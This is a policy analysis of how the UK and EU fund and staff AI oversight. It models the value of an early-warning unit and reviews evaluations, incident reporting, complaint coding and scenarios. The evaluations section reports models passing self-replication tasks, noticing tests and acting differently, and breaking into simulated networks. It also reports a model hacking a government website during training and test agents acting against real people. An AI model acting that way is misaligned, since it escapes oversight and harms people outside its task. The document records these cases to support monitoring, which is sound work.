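An opinion piece in the Indian newspaper Mint describes AISI as the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models. It puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for CAISI, and AISI's 2025 settlement at £240 million.

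The £240 million and the £66 million are probably the same money counted in different ways. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the £240 million was part of the 2025 Spending Review, which set the UK government's day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets up to 2029–30. Spread out from 2026–27, £240 million comes to £80 million a year over three years or £60 million a year over four, and the £66 million falls between the two. The £240 million was also part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI action plan, so it should not be added to that either.

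The ratio of AISI's funding to CAISI's depends heavily on which of these sums are compared. At an illustrative exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million, almost nine times CAISI's funding. If the new £120 million arrives evenly over three years on top of the £66 million, the ratio rises to about 14 to 1. Comparing the £240 million with one year of American funding gives 31 to 1, which is wrong because the periods differ. All of these ratios compare whole budgets, and nobody has published the share that each body spends on early warning.

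Comparing staff numbers can also mislead. Even if all of AISI's roughly 100 people earned £145,000, the most it pays below its senior leadership, their salaries would come to £14.5 million, or 22% of a £66 million budget. Pensions and other employment costs would add something, and the headcount may leave out some staff, but most of the money probably goes on other things, such as computing and outside contracts. Splitting the whole budget by staff time could therefore be inaccurate. Large computing bills need to be split separately, based on which tests used the machines.

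The reported figures for the EU are all headcounts. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from the Swedish business news site Dagens PS, gives the AI Office about 145 staff in total, of whom an estimated 35 or so supervise the most capable models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models. The 35 and the 36 are almost certainly the same people. The total of 145 will also include people who work on other parts of the AI Act or on different subjects, so it is not comparable with AISI's 100.

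The third figure is harder to interpret. On 31 July AP reported that the office was adding 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. If they were all new and all joined the unit of 36, it would have 74 people. But AP also described the launch of a new team, and 38 is close to 36, so the report may describe the existing unit. The following week Dagens PS put the figure at around 35, which also suggests that the unit had not doubled. Until the Commission publishes a breakdown, 36 is the best estimate and 74 a possible upper limit.

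Dagens PS says that supervising the most capable models will probably take more than 150 people, about four times as many as the unit has. That estimate covers all supervision, much of which is enforcement, so it can't show how many people the office needs for early warning.

Not all 36 staff work on early warning now, because the office also has to investigate companies. Laura Lazaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Dagens PS that the Commission must resist the temptation to spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. She thinks it should not choose what to supervise based on headlines. An audit could test whether it does by recording which risks the staff worked on as well as what kind of work they did.

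### Regulators that deal with known harms are short of money too

An audit that covered only bodies with AI in their names would miss much of the work on known harms. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Few are likely to have a separate budget line for it, so an auditor would have to ask each one how much time its staff spend on AI cases.

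The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget is particularly tight. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that it had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012. In 2012, that was the minimum the commission needed to carry out its legal duties, and Stephenson said the freeze amounted to a 35% cut. She called resources the greatest hurdle to regulating AI.

If the 35% figure is right, the commission would need about £26.3 million a year to have the buying power it had in 2012, which is £9.2 million more than it gets now. The extra £9.2 million is about a seventh of AISI's annual budget. The exact gap depends on the measure of inflation, and a regulator asking for money has a reason to choose a comparison that makes its funding look low, so an auditor should check the figure against the commission's accounts. The £17.1 million also has to cover all of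 the commission's work on equality and human rights, and AI is only one part of that.

AISI is unlikely to fill this gap, because DSIT announced in 2025 that the institute would not focus on bias. A person rejected by a biased hiring tool therefore depends on older regulators. The Treasury's list of AI investments on 24 October 2026 included nothing for the equality commission, Ofcom or the data protection regulator.

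The committee heard that existing law already covers most discrimination by AI. But regulators lack capacity, and Computer Weekly reports that this makes much of their enforcement reactive. With more staff, the equality commission could test popular hiring tools before complaints arrived, and might notice a new form of discrimination before it spread to many employers. Some of the money regulators need for known harms would therefore also pay for early warning.

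The share a government spends on early warning can be a misleading measure, because it rises when reactive work is cut. Suppose early warning gets £20 million and reactive work £80 million (both figures are illustrative). If a minister cuts reactive work to £60 million, the early-warning share rises from 20% to 25%, although nobody has been hired to look for new risks and fewer people are helping victims. The audit should publish the sums in pounds alongside the percentages, and list the work that each body had to turn away.

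## Deciding how much to spend on early warning

An audit may show that a government spends £8 million a year on early warning, but not whether that is too much or too little. To judge this, someone has to estimate how much harm the work prevents and compare it with the cost. The inputs to this comparison are mostly guesses, and people disagree about how much weight to give them when AI is already hurting identifiable people.

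### A yearly value

Take one harm that might happen in a given year, such as a wave of AI-run attacks on banks. Early warning reduces the damage only if the attacks are really coming, the unit notices in time and somebody then does something useful. Multiplying these factors by the size of the loss gives the expected benefit. Subtracting the cost of false alarms and of the unit itself gives the yearly value, V:

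V = p × d × m × L − f × C − K

- p is the chance that the harm happens in a given year
- d is the chance that scanning gives a timely warning that nobody else would have given
- m is the share of the loss that a timely response avoids
- L is the loss without a warning
- f is the number of false alarms a year, and C is the cost of each
- K is the yearly cost of the unit

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose p is 5%, d is 30%, m is 20% and L is £5 billion. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.2 × £5 billion, or £15 million a year. One false alarm a year costs £2 million and the unit costs £8 million, which leaves a net value of £5 million. The break-even value of p is the £10 million of costs divided by d × m × L, which is £300 million. The unit therefore pays for itself if the yearly chance of the attacks is above about 3.3%.

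It is easy to overstate d, because d excludes anything the government would have heard anyway. Anthropic itself announced that its Mythos model was good at hacking, so a unit that sent ministers the same news that week would have added nothing.

m has to allow for the chance that nobody acts. An m of 20% could combine a 40% chance that ministers respond with a response that halves the loss. When journalists wrote about sexual deepfakes in 2017, governments did little for years. If they would have ignored their own scanners too, m was close to zero, and even perfect scanning would have been worth almost nothing by this measure.

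The formula leaves out the cost of responding to a correct warning. If that cost were £100 million, the government would pay it in at most 1.5% of years (p × d), which averages at most £1.5 million a year. This is small in this example, but the cost could easily outweigh the benefit if the response were, say, shutting down a payment system for a week.

### Which guesses matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

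| Input | Starting value | Net value if halved | Net value if doubled | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 5% | −£2.5m | £20m | 3.3% |
| d | 30% | −£2.5m | £20m | 20% |
| m | 20% | −£2.5m | £20m | 13.3% |
| L | £5bn | −£2.5m | £20m | £3.3bn |
| f | 1 | £6m | £3m | 3.5 |
| C | £2m | £6m | £3m | £7m |
| K | £8m | £9m | −£3m | £13m |

Any one of the first four inputs can fall by a third before the unit starts to lose money. But errors in the same direction compound. If the true values of all four are a quarter below the guesses, the benefit is only £4.7 million and the unit loses £5.3 million a year, whereas the benefit is £36.6 million if they are all a quarter above. A unit that writes its own business case has a reason to be optimistic about all four inputs, so somebody else should probably choose at least p and L.

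False alarms may do more damage than their low cost in the table suggests. With these numbers, the unit gives a useful warning in 1.5% of years, or about once every 67 years, and a false alarm every year. Ministers who had heard dozens of false alarms would probably stop listening, and m would fall. A real unit would do better because the same staff would watch many harms at once, and the benefits would add up. If it watched ten unrelated harms of this size equally well, it would give a useful warning about every seven years. It would also raise more false alarms, and nobody can say how many until someone has measured how accurate its scanning is.

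### The last pound

A positive net value means that the unit is better than nothing, but the money might still do more good elsewhere. To check, a government can compare the benefit of the last pound spent on early warning with that of the last pound spent on a known harm.

That requires a guess at how d changes with the budget. The next table assumes that the first few staff cover the most obvious sources, that later staff find less, and that a team of any size raises one false alarm a year. These figures are also illustrative.

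| Unit's budget | d | Benefit if p is 5% | Net value if p is 1% | Net value if p is 5% | Net value if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £4m | 20% | £10m | −£4m | £4m | £34m |
| £8m | 30% | £15m | −£7m | £5m | £50m |
| £12m | 35% | £17.5m | −£10.5m | £3.5m | £56m |
| £16m | 37% | £18.5m | −£14.3m | £0.5m | £56m |

If p is 5%, the first £4 million prevents £10 million of losses, the second £4 million prevents another £5 million, and the third only £2.5 million. A minister looking at early warning alone would stop at £8 million.

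Suppose that a police team working on fraud with cloned voices could prevent £6 million of losses with an extra £4 million. The minister should then give the police the scanning unit's second £4 million, which would prevent only £5 million of losses if the unit kept it. Comparing average returns would lead to the wrong choice. An £8 million unit prevents £1.88 of losses per pound on average, and the police would prevent £1.50, but the unit's last £4 million prevents only £1.25 per pound. If the police had already dealt with the easier cases and could prevent only £3 million of losses with the extra money, the scanning unit should keep it.

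Measuring harm in pounds leaves out a lot. A pensioner who loses £1,000 suffers more than a bank that loses £1,000, so a fair comparison would give the pensioner's loss more weight. A team that gets sexual deepfakes taken down prevents fear and humiliation, which have no market price. If the minister leaves such harms out because they are hard to price, the calculation will be biased towards programmes that prevent financial losses.

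### When nobody knows the probability

For the most serious risks, p is the hardest input to estimate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts could see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. They estimated the chance of catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. On average, they put the chance for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21% if organisations and governments took no extra measures. That is about 4.6% a year, close to the 5% in the example.

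This offers little comfort, because the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this combined chance, and they note that the risks are probably linked, but it gives a rough idea of how pessimistic the panel was. They also describe the experts' figures as a summary of beliefs, which nobody has checked against how often such events happen. Forecasters in tournaments gave much lower chances, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for far bigger disasters, with one tournament setting its threshold at 800 million deaths.

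The same study offers a rough guide to m. When the experts assumed that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures, the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%, a cut of about 43%. That cut reflects all reasonable measures, including those taken without an early warning, so the share due to a warning should be smaller. An m of 20% is therefore possible, but nothing in the study supports that specific figure, and different experts may have imagined quite different measures.

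Even if everyone agreed on p, the answer would depend on whose losses count. At an illustrative $1.30 to the pound, a worldwide loss of $100 billion is about £77 billion. With p at 4.6% and d and m as before, the unit would be worth about £212 million a year to the world. If Britain bore 3% of the loss, roughly its share of world output, and counted only that share, the benefit would be about £6 million. The unit and its false alarms cost £10 million, so the work could be a poor investment for the Treasury even though its worldwide benefit would far exceed its cost.

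Some argue that rough estimates are good enough. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on prevention, even counting only the benefits to people alive now. Based on published estimates, they put the average American's risk of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade at about 1%. They accept that this figure is uncertain, but say that knowing a risk exceeds some low value is often enough. The break-even calculation above uses the same reasoning, which works well when spending is low.

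This reasoning becomes unreliable when it is extended to very unlikely disasters. Suppose that each year there is a 1-in-100,000 chance of an AI disaster that kills 10 million people in Britain, and that the Treasury values each life at £2 million (again, illustrative figures). With the same d and m, this risk alone adds £12 million a year to the benefit, more than the cost of the unit. Yet nobody can tell a 1-in-100,000 chance from a 1-in-10-million chance, which would add only £120,000. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people can defend almost any level of precautionary spending by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe.

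Leaving such risks out is no better. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, according to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They also note that although pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, the government's plans did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as Covid-19.

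If p may be unknowable, it makes more sense to fund a minimum capacity that would be useful in many different futures than to try to calculate the best budget precisely. This capacity might consist of a few people who search for new risks full time, can get a new model tested quickly, and know whom to call in companies, other governments and the minister's office. Much of this would be useful whether the next problem was a cyberattack, a biological threat or something nobody has thought of yet. In a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues found that the ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked highly under most of the decision rules they tried. But they rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, and their method ranks priorities but does not show how much to spend.

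In the budget table, which uses invented numbers, having no unit is the riskiest choice. If p could be anywhere between 1% and 20%, a government without a unit might miss out on £56 million a year. A £4 million unit reduces the largest possible shortfall to £22 million, and if the risk turns out to be low, the government loses only £4 million a year. An £8 million unit reduces the largest shortfall further, to £7 million, but a different range for p could easily change which size does best, so the argument for having a unit is much stronger than the argument for any particular size.

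Ministers may treat the minimum as the right amount and never increase it. They can make this less likely by defining the minimum as a list of tasks instead of a sum, since £4 million will pay for fewer specialists every year, and by reviewing it whenever the unit finds more leads than it can follow up.

### Known harms or emerging risks

Many people who want known harms to come first would reject this way of deciding. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite a related complaint from Alex Hanna and Emily Bender that talk of speculative future systems draws attention away from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies.

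Victims of known harms can ask for help now, which probable future victims cannot do. Many people would think it wrong for Ofcom to turn away a woman whose face is in a fake sexual video because a calculation favoured scanning for future risks. The evidence on known harms is also firmer, since a regulator can count complaints and check whether its action reduced them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records a stronger objection, that it is invalid to assign any probability to AI doom. If that is right, nobody can use the formula for extinction, though it could still work for bank fraud or cyberattacks.

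Regulators also have legal duties. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes effects on fundamental rights. The Center was objecting to a draft code for AI developers that left discrimination and privacy off its list of selected risks. A regulator can often choose which cases to pursue, but it can't drop part of the law because spending the money elsewhere would do more good.

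The case for putting emerging risks first relies mainly on irreversibility and lead time. A platform can take down a picture, although that doesn't undo all the damage, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading. A government that spends too little on fraud this year can spend more next year and help next year's victims, but it can't go back and buy a warning it missed. *Big bang, low bar* argues in reply to *Nature* that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. In the formula, a loss ten times as large cuts the break-even value of p from 3.3% to 0.33%.

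Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants the EU to act before a major incident. She told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its small enforcement staff on the few companies developing the most capable models. But the danger may be much less likely than those who warn of it think. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about speculative threats make other causes, such as poverty and climate change, more attractive. Overspending on precaution also harms people, but they are hard to identify because nobody knows whom the money would otherwise have helped.

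A House of Lords committee said that fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee also thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, and noted the lack of early-warning indicators. This gives governments a good reason to fund at least a small scanning unit, even if they expect it to find nothing catastrophic.

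Others want enforcement to cover a broader range of risks. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT wants the Commission to address the full spectrum of risks, rather than let headlines about cyberattacks and loss of control drive enforcement. She also wants it to ask whether developers have properly considered fundamental rights and risks to society. *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, which she wrote with Harris and Caroli, had already made a similar case about the draft code.

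A small office that covers many risks has few staff for each. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists five kinds of large-scale harm that developers of the most advanced models must address, ranging from chemical incidents to manipulation. If the AI Office divided its 36 model evaluators equally among them, each kind would get about seven people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that he hoped the office would not waste its energy on "niche concerns" and would align itself with the Commission's platform regulators. He did not say which concerns he meant, and people often disagree about which concerns are niche.

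Lazaro Cabrera and Touzet would probably divide those 36 people differently, but neither wants the office to choose what it looks at based on recent incidents. They have a point, and it applies to scanners too, because a unit that spends the year after a hacking incident looking for more hacking is working almost reactively.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggests a less political way to sort risks, by urgency, which it judges by the harm already occurring, how fast it could spread and how long there is to intervene. It recommends long-term monitoring for risks whose consequences may be widespread but build up slowly. A risk can be reclassified as capabilities spread or safeguards improve. Sorting risks this way helps decide when to do each kind of work, but it doesn't settle how many people should do it.

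The arguments for spending on known harms don't show that early warning should get nothing, and a regulator still has duties to people already hurt even though some disasters are irreversible. A sensible government would first pay for its legal duties and a minimum early-warning capacity. It could then divide the rest by comparing how much good the last pound spent on each area would do, giving fair weight to harms that have no price.

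### Does talk of existential risk distract people?

The complaint that dramatic future risks crowd out present harms is partly about public attention, and Hoes and Gilardi tested that part. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much impact they would have.

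Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also thought AI was slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the third, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

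One contrary result came from the second experiment, where the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, this fall narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051). There was no such fall in the larger third experiment. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and none in the third were, so the headlines could still distract people in Britain somewhat from immediate harms.

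The commentary *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from this research that the distraction claim is simply untrue. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Hoes's claim is right, at least for the people in the experiments in the minutes after they read the headlines.

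Setting a budget requires trade-offs that the participants didn't face. They could worry more about extinction without worrying less about fraud, and could rate both risks as high as they liked. A minister with £20 million can't give all of it to both, and a specialist who spends a week testing for biological risks can't spend the same week on a discrimination case. The participants were also members of the public who had read a few headlines once, whereas officials hear from lobbyists, scientists and ministers for years. Public concern might influence a budget, but so do deadlines, legal duties and the interests of whoever drafts it.

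Finding out whether spending on one concern takes money from another would require tracking the spending and staffing of several bodies over several years, to see what shrank when something else grew. AISI offers one example, but the evidence is mixed. In 2025 the government decided that the institute would not focus on bias, which looks like one concern displacing another. However, the institute gained its criminal misuse team at the same time, so at least some of the attention went to other known harms.

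## Choosing what to watch and where the information comes from

An early-warning unit with £4 million or £8 million a year can follow only a small part of what happens in AI, so it has to decide early what to leave out. Two proposals from before AISI existed are still a good place to start.

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, wanted governments to measure AI themselves instead of calling in experts after each surprise. They suggested measuring both the systems people already use and the new capabilities emerging in research. Their main example of a system in use was face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems worked less well for some genders and skin types. The following year NIST tested more than 100 systems and also found large differences between groups. Whittlestone and Clark thought such audits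 were too rare, because companies keep updating their systems and a product that passes in March might fail in June.

They also argued that governments could have anticipated many of AI's effects, including deepfakes, because the technology had been in research for more than a decade. This is only partly right, because a government that tracked the quality of computer-generated images would have known that fakes were improving, but it would have had to read the Reddit forum to learn who was making them and whom they depicted.

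Two years later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) reviewed seven trackers, including Stanford's AI Index and a public database of AI incidents. Some appeared only once a year, and some depended on volunteers or on whatever companies chose to disclose. The institute pointed out that a government can do more because it can require companies to report in a standard form and can keep their commercial secrets confidential. It proposed three pilot projects for Britain: a public record of harms from AI, regular figures on the use of computing power, and a request that leading developers tell the government when they begin a large training run.

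Governments have since built much more of the capability testing that Whittlestone and Clark proposed than of the rest. They wanted governments to test only what an ordinary customer could buy, but AISI goes further and often tests models before release. They also worried that a government might set up a measurement body with no connection to its decisions. AISI seems to have avoided this, at least by the government's own account. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (UK government, 2025) says its findings feed into daily work with AI companies and national security bodies. Measuring what AI does to people after release is less advanced, and AISI still can't make a developer tell it about a training run.

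### Model evaluations

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 systems. In the simplest tests, models answer questions or solve hacking puzzles that a computer can mark. In harder ones, they write laboratory instructions or attack a simulated company network. Experts also try to get past the models' safeguards, and some studies compare people working with and without AI help. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model. It does not name the models in its results or publish details of its most dangerous tasks.

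| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for an apprentice | Just over 10% success, early 2024 | 50%, late 2025 |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers | 5%, 2023 | 60%, 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below experts with PhDs, 2022 | About 60% above them, 2025 |

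The human studies measure something closer to real harm than these scores do. People with no scientific training who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). But writing instructions is very different from carrying them out in a laboratory.

Repeating a measurement can show that the pace of progress has changed. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could finish, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and that two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. The difference between the two rates matters for planning.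 AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. A year of growth would raise that task length to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

By then AISI was running out of tests hard enough to measure what the models could do. Only six tasks in the set were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI could still calculate a trend only because it limited how much text each model could process per task. AISI also had just two simulated company networks, and Mythos Preview solved both.

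AISI therefore built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the first model to try it broke in.

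Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main caveats to this result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC does not think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. That seems fair, since many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy even if they have people watching them.

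A pass-or-fail test gives very little warning when one model always fails and the next always succeeds. Counting the steps a model completes is better, and AISI already does this for an older 32-step network. AISI also needs the next test ready before models solve the current one. Most of the cost is in building tests, because a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168. A unit that budgets for running tests but not for replacing them will soon run out of useful ones.

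AISI found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so the gap shows roughly how long defenders have to prepare after a closed model is released. If it stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could arrive by mid-2027. Haigh also expects one during 2027, but defenders shouldn't count on having that long, because the gap has been shrinking.

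Evaluations miss anything nobody has written a test for, and they show what a model can do, which may differ from what people use it for. The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that some models can also tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. AISI ran an automated check on more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model reasoning about doing badly on purpose, though a few noticed the test and acted differently. The check could have missed a model that hid its reasoning.

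AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. A test just before release can't catch these risks. Earlier access would help, but for now AISI can get it only if developers agree.

### Incident and near-miss reports

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Near misses are especially useful for early warning because officials can learn from them before anyone is hurt.

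Most public collections cover near misses poorly because they start from news stories. The AI Incident Database, for example, takes press reports and user submissions. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought this would favour spectacular failures over small faults that affect many people. Official reporting is often no better. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They used public information up to the end of August 2026, so they may have missed some confidential arrangements.

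A company whose model has caused an incident has reasons to keep quiet. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore argues that governments should require developers to report incidents, dangerous capabilities and their stocks of AI hardware, and should protect employees who speak up. The argument is particularly strong for incidents, because AISI can often repeat a capability test itself but can't reconstruct an incident inside a company unless the company cooperates.

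How much warning a reporting law gives depends on what must be reported, how soon, and to whom. If the law covers only serious harm, near misses will go unreported. If it covers only products on the market, it will miss cases like the OpenAI model that hacked an Australian government website during training. If the deadline is several months, other developers will learn of a problem too late to protect themselves. If reports go only to an enforcement team, its lawyers may close each case without noticing that three companies have had the same fault.

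Enforcement can discourage reporting too. A developer that expects a fine for every near miss will probably define "near miss" as narrowly as it can. Regulators could promise not to punish companies for near misses they report promptly, but this would sometimes protect a careless firm. A reasonable compromise is to limit the promise to events that hurt nobody and whose causes the company has since fixed.

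The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of incidents, because reports will rise when a new reporting law takes effect, even if AI is no more dangerous than before. The unit should record each change in the reporting rules and compare only the kinds of event that companies had to report both before and after the change.

To use this source, a unit needs a legal right to the reports and a few analysts who can call on technical specialists. Those specialists may be busy with the incident itself, and an incident can also interrupt monitoring. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and put several teams on improving security after agents in one of its own tests acted against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI resumed most testing around 1 October.

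### Data on real use

AISI's Societal Resilience Team studies how people use AI once it is on the market. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's first priorities as overreliance on AI in critical services, emotional dependence, fraud and other crime, and instability in the financial system. The team also wants to find uses that developers didn't expect and employers haven't approved.

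The *Trends Report* describes a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, of whom 33% had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year and 4% did so every day. AISI also studied an online community for users of Character.AI, a service that offers artificial companions. Its members normally wrote about 33 posts an hour. During one outage, they wrote more than 30 times as many, and many posts during outages described anxiety or lost sleep. These data cost very little to collect and show that some users were already in trouble, but they can't establish how common dependence is, because the people who post during an outage are probably the most attached.

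For finance, AISI looked at publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to other software. It sorted more than 1,000 of them by how much they let an agent do alone. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. Nobody checked whether the tools worked as advertised or how many people used them.

Surveys are slow to detect small changes. If one survey finds that 4% of people use AI daily for emotional support, a second survey of the same size would have to find at least 5.3% for the rise to be clearly more than chance, even if both samples were random. Repeating the survey every month would therefore add little. Twice a year is enough, and the money would be better spent on a larger sample.

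Companies have far more detailed information about how people use their AI systems than any survey can provide, but a government usually needs their consent or a legal power to get it. Privacy law also limits what officials can do with it. Complaints are easier to obtain because regulators already receive them.

### How complaints can reveal a new problem

A regulator normally opens a complaint, decides whether anyone broke the law and closes it. To use complaints for early warning, someone also has to record the features the cases share. A regulator could adapt the scheme sketched below.

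| Field | Possible codes | A change worth noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Lost money, sexual image, unfair refusal, bad advice, other | A rise in "other" |
| Person harmed | Public figure, private adult, child, business | A harm moves from celebrities to private people |
| What the AI did | Copied a voice, made an image, gave advice, acted alone, unclear | Agents begin to act without instructions |
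| Who or what was deceived | A person, an AI agent, a security check | Fraudsters begin to target agents |
| Skill the offender needed | Specialist, hobbyist, anyone with an app, unknown | Software makes the offence easy |
| Match with earlier cases | Close, partial, none | Several cases match each other but nothing older |

This scheme might have helped with sexual deepfakes in early 2018. The code for the harm would have stayed the same, but the code for the person harmed would have changed from "public figure" to "private adult", and the code for the skill needed from "hobbyist" to "anyone with an app". Those two changes made mass use likely, and a regulator that recorded only "fake image" would have missed both. The scheme would still have depended on some of the women in the videos complaining, and many may not have known that the videos existed or where to complain.

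Suppose that regulators together receive 400 AI complaints a month and track 100 unusual combinations of codes, each of which appears about once a month (all illustrative figures). Then five people complain in one month that a seller's website tricked their shopping agent. Nobody would notice five extra complaints in a total of 400. But if complaints arrive independently, a combination that averages one a month reaches five or more by chance only about 0.4% of the time. If the regulators flag every combination that reaches five, they will get about four false alarms a year across all 100 combinations. If they flag at four, they will get about 23.

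The lower number is probably better here, because each alarm only requires someone to read four complaints. The standard should be much higher for alarms that oblige a minister or regulator to act.

The regulators would have to pool their figures. A fake sexual image might go to Ofcom, a data breach to the Information Commissioner's Office, an unfair rejection to the Equality and Human Rights Commission and a financial scam to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). If the five complaints about shopping agents went to these four bodies, each would have one or two and none would see a pattern. They can share codes and monthly counts without revealing anybody's name.

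Coding 400 complaints a month would take 20 hours at three minutes each. An AI model could do the first pass, but a person should check a sample, and two people should code some of the same complaints separately to see whether they agree. When several complaints under "other" have something in common, staff should create a new code for them and recode complaints from the past few months to include the first cases.

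This lets casework support early warning at little cost, and it gives the unit a reason to stay in regular contact with people who deal with victims. It works badly when victims don't know that AI was involved, as may happen with a biased hiring tool, so regulators also need to test such tools themselves.

### Expert scanning and scenarios

Some risks can't appear in complaints yet because hardly anyone uses the products involved. On 10 June 2026 the FCA, which regulates British financial firms, published its first horizon scan. A law firm's summary on Mondaq describes three scenarios for 2030: people let AI agents manage their money, criminals use AI to fabricate entire trails of evidence, and software carries out payments and contracts automatically.

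The first scenario includes a danger that existing measures would miss. People may approve their agent's requests as casually as they accept cookies on a website. Sellers could then design offers that get past the agent's checks while still meeting the formal disclosure rules. Customers might never find out, and so never complain. Because the earlier scan identified this possibility, the coding scheme records whether the fraud deceived a person or an agent.

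DSIT published a broader set of scenarios around the international AI safety summit of November 2023. Bourne and Ismail summarise them in *Policymaking for Frontier AI in 2030*. The scenarios combine five uncertainties: what AI can do, who controls it, how safe it is, how people use it and how countries get on. They range from powerful but unpredictable open-source models to a world in which AI disappoints investors. DSIT gathered the evidence quickly and acknowledged that the scenarios might become outdated.

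The disappointing scenario, in which AI has improved only somewhat by 2030, is now hard to reconcile with what AISI found in December 2026. The scenario about open-source models has become more relevant as the gap between open and closed models has narrowed. DSIT could use such changes to decide which scenarios deserve more work, but only if someone reviews the scenarios regularly.

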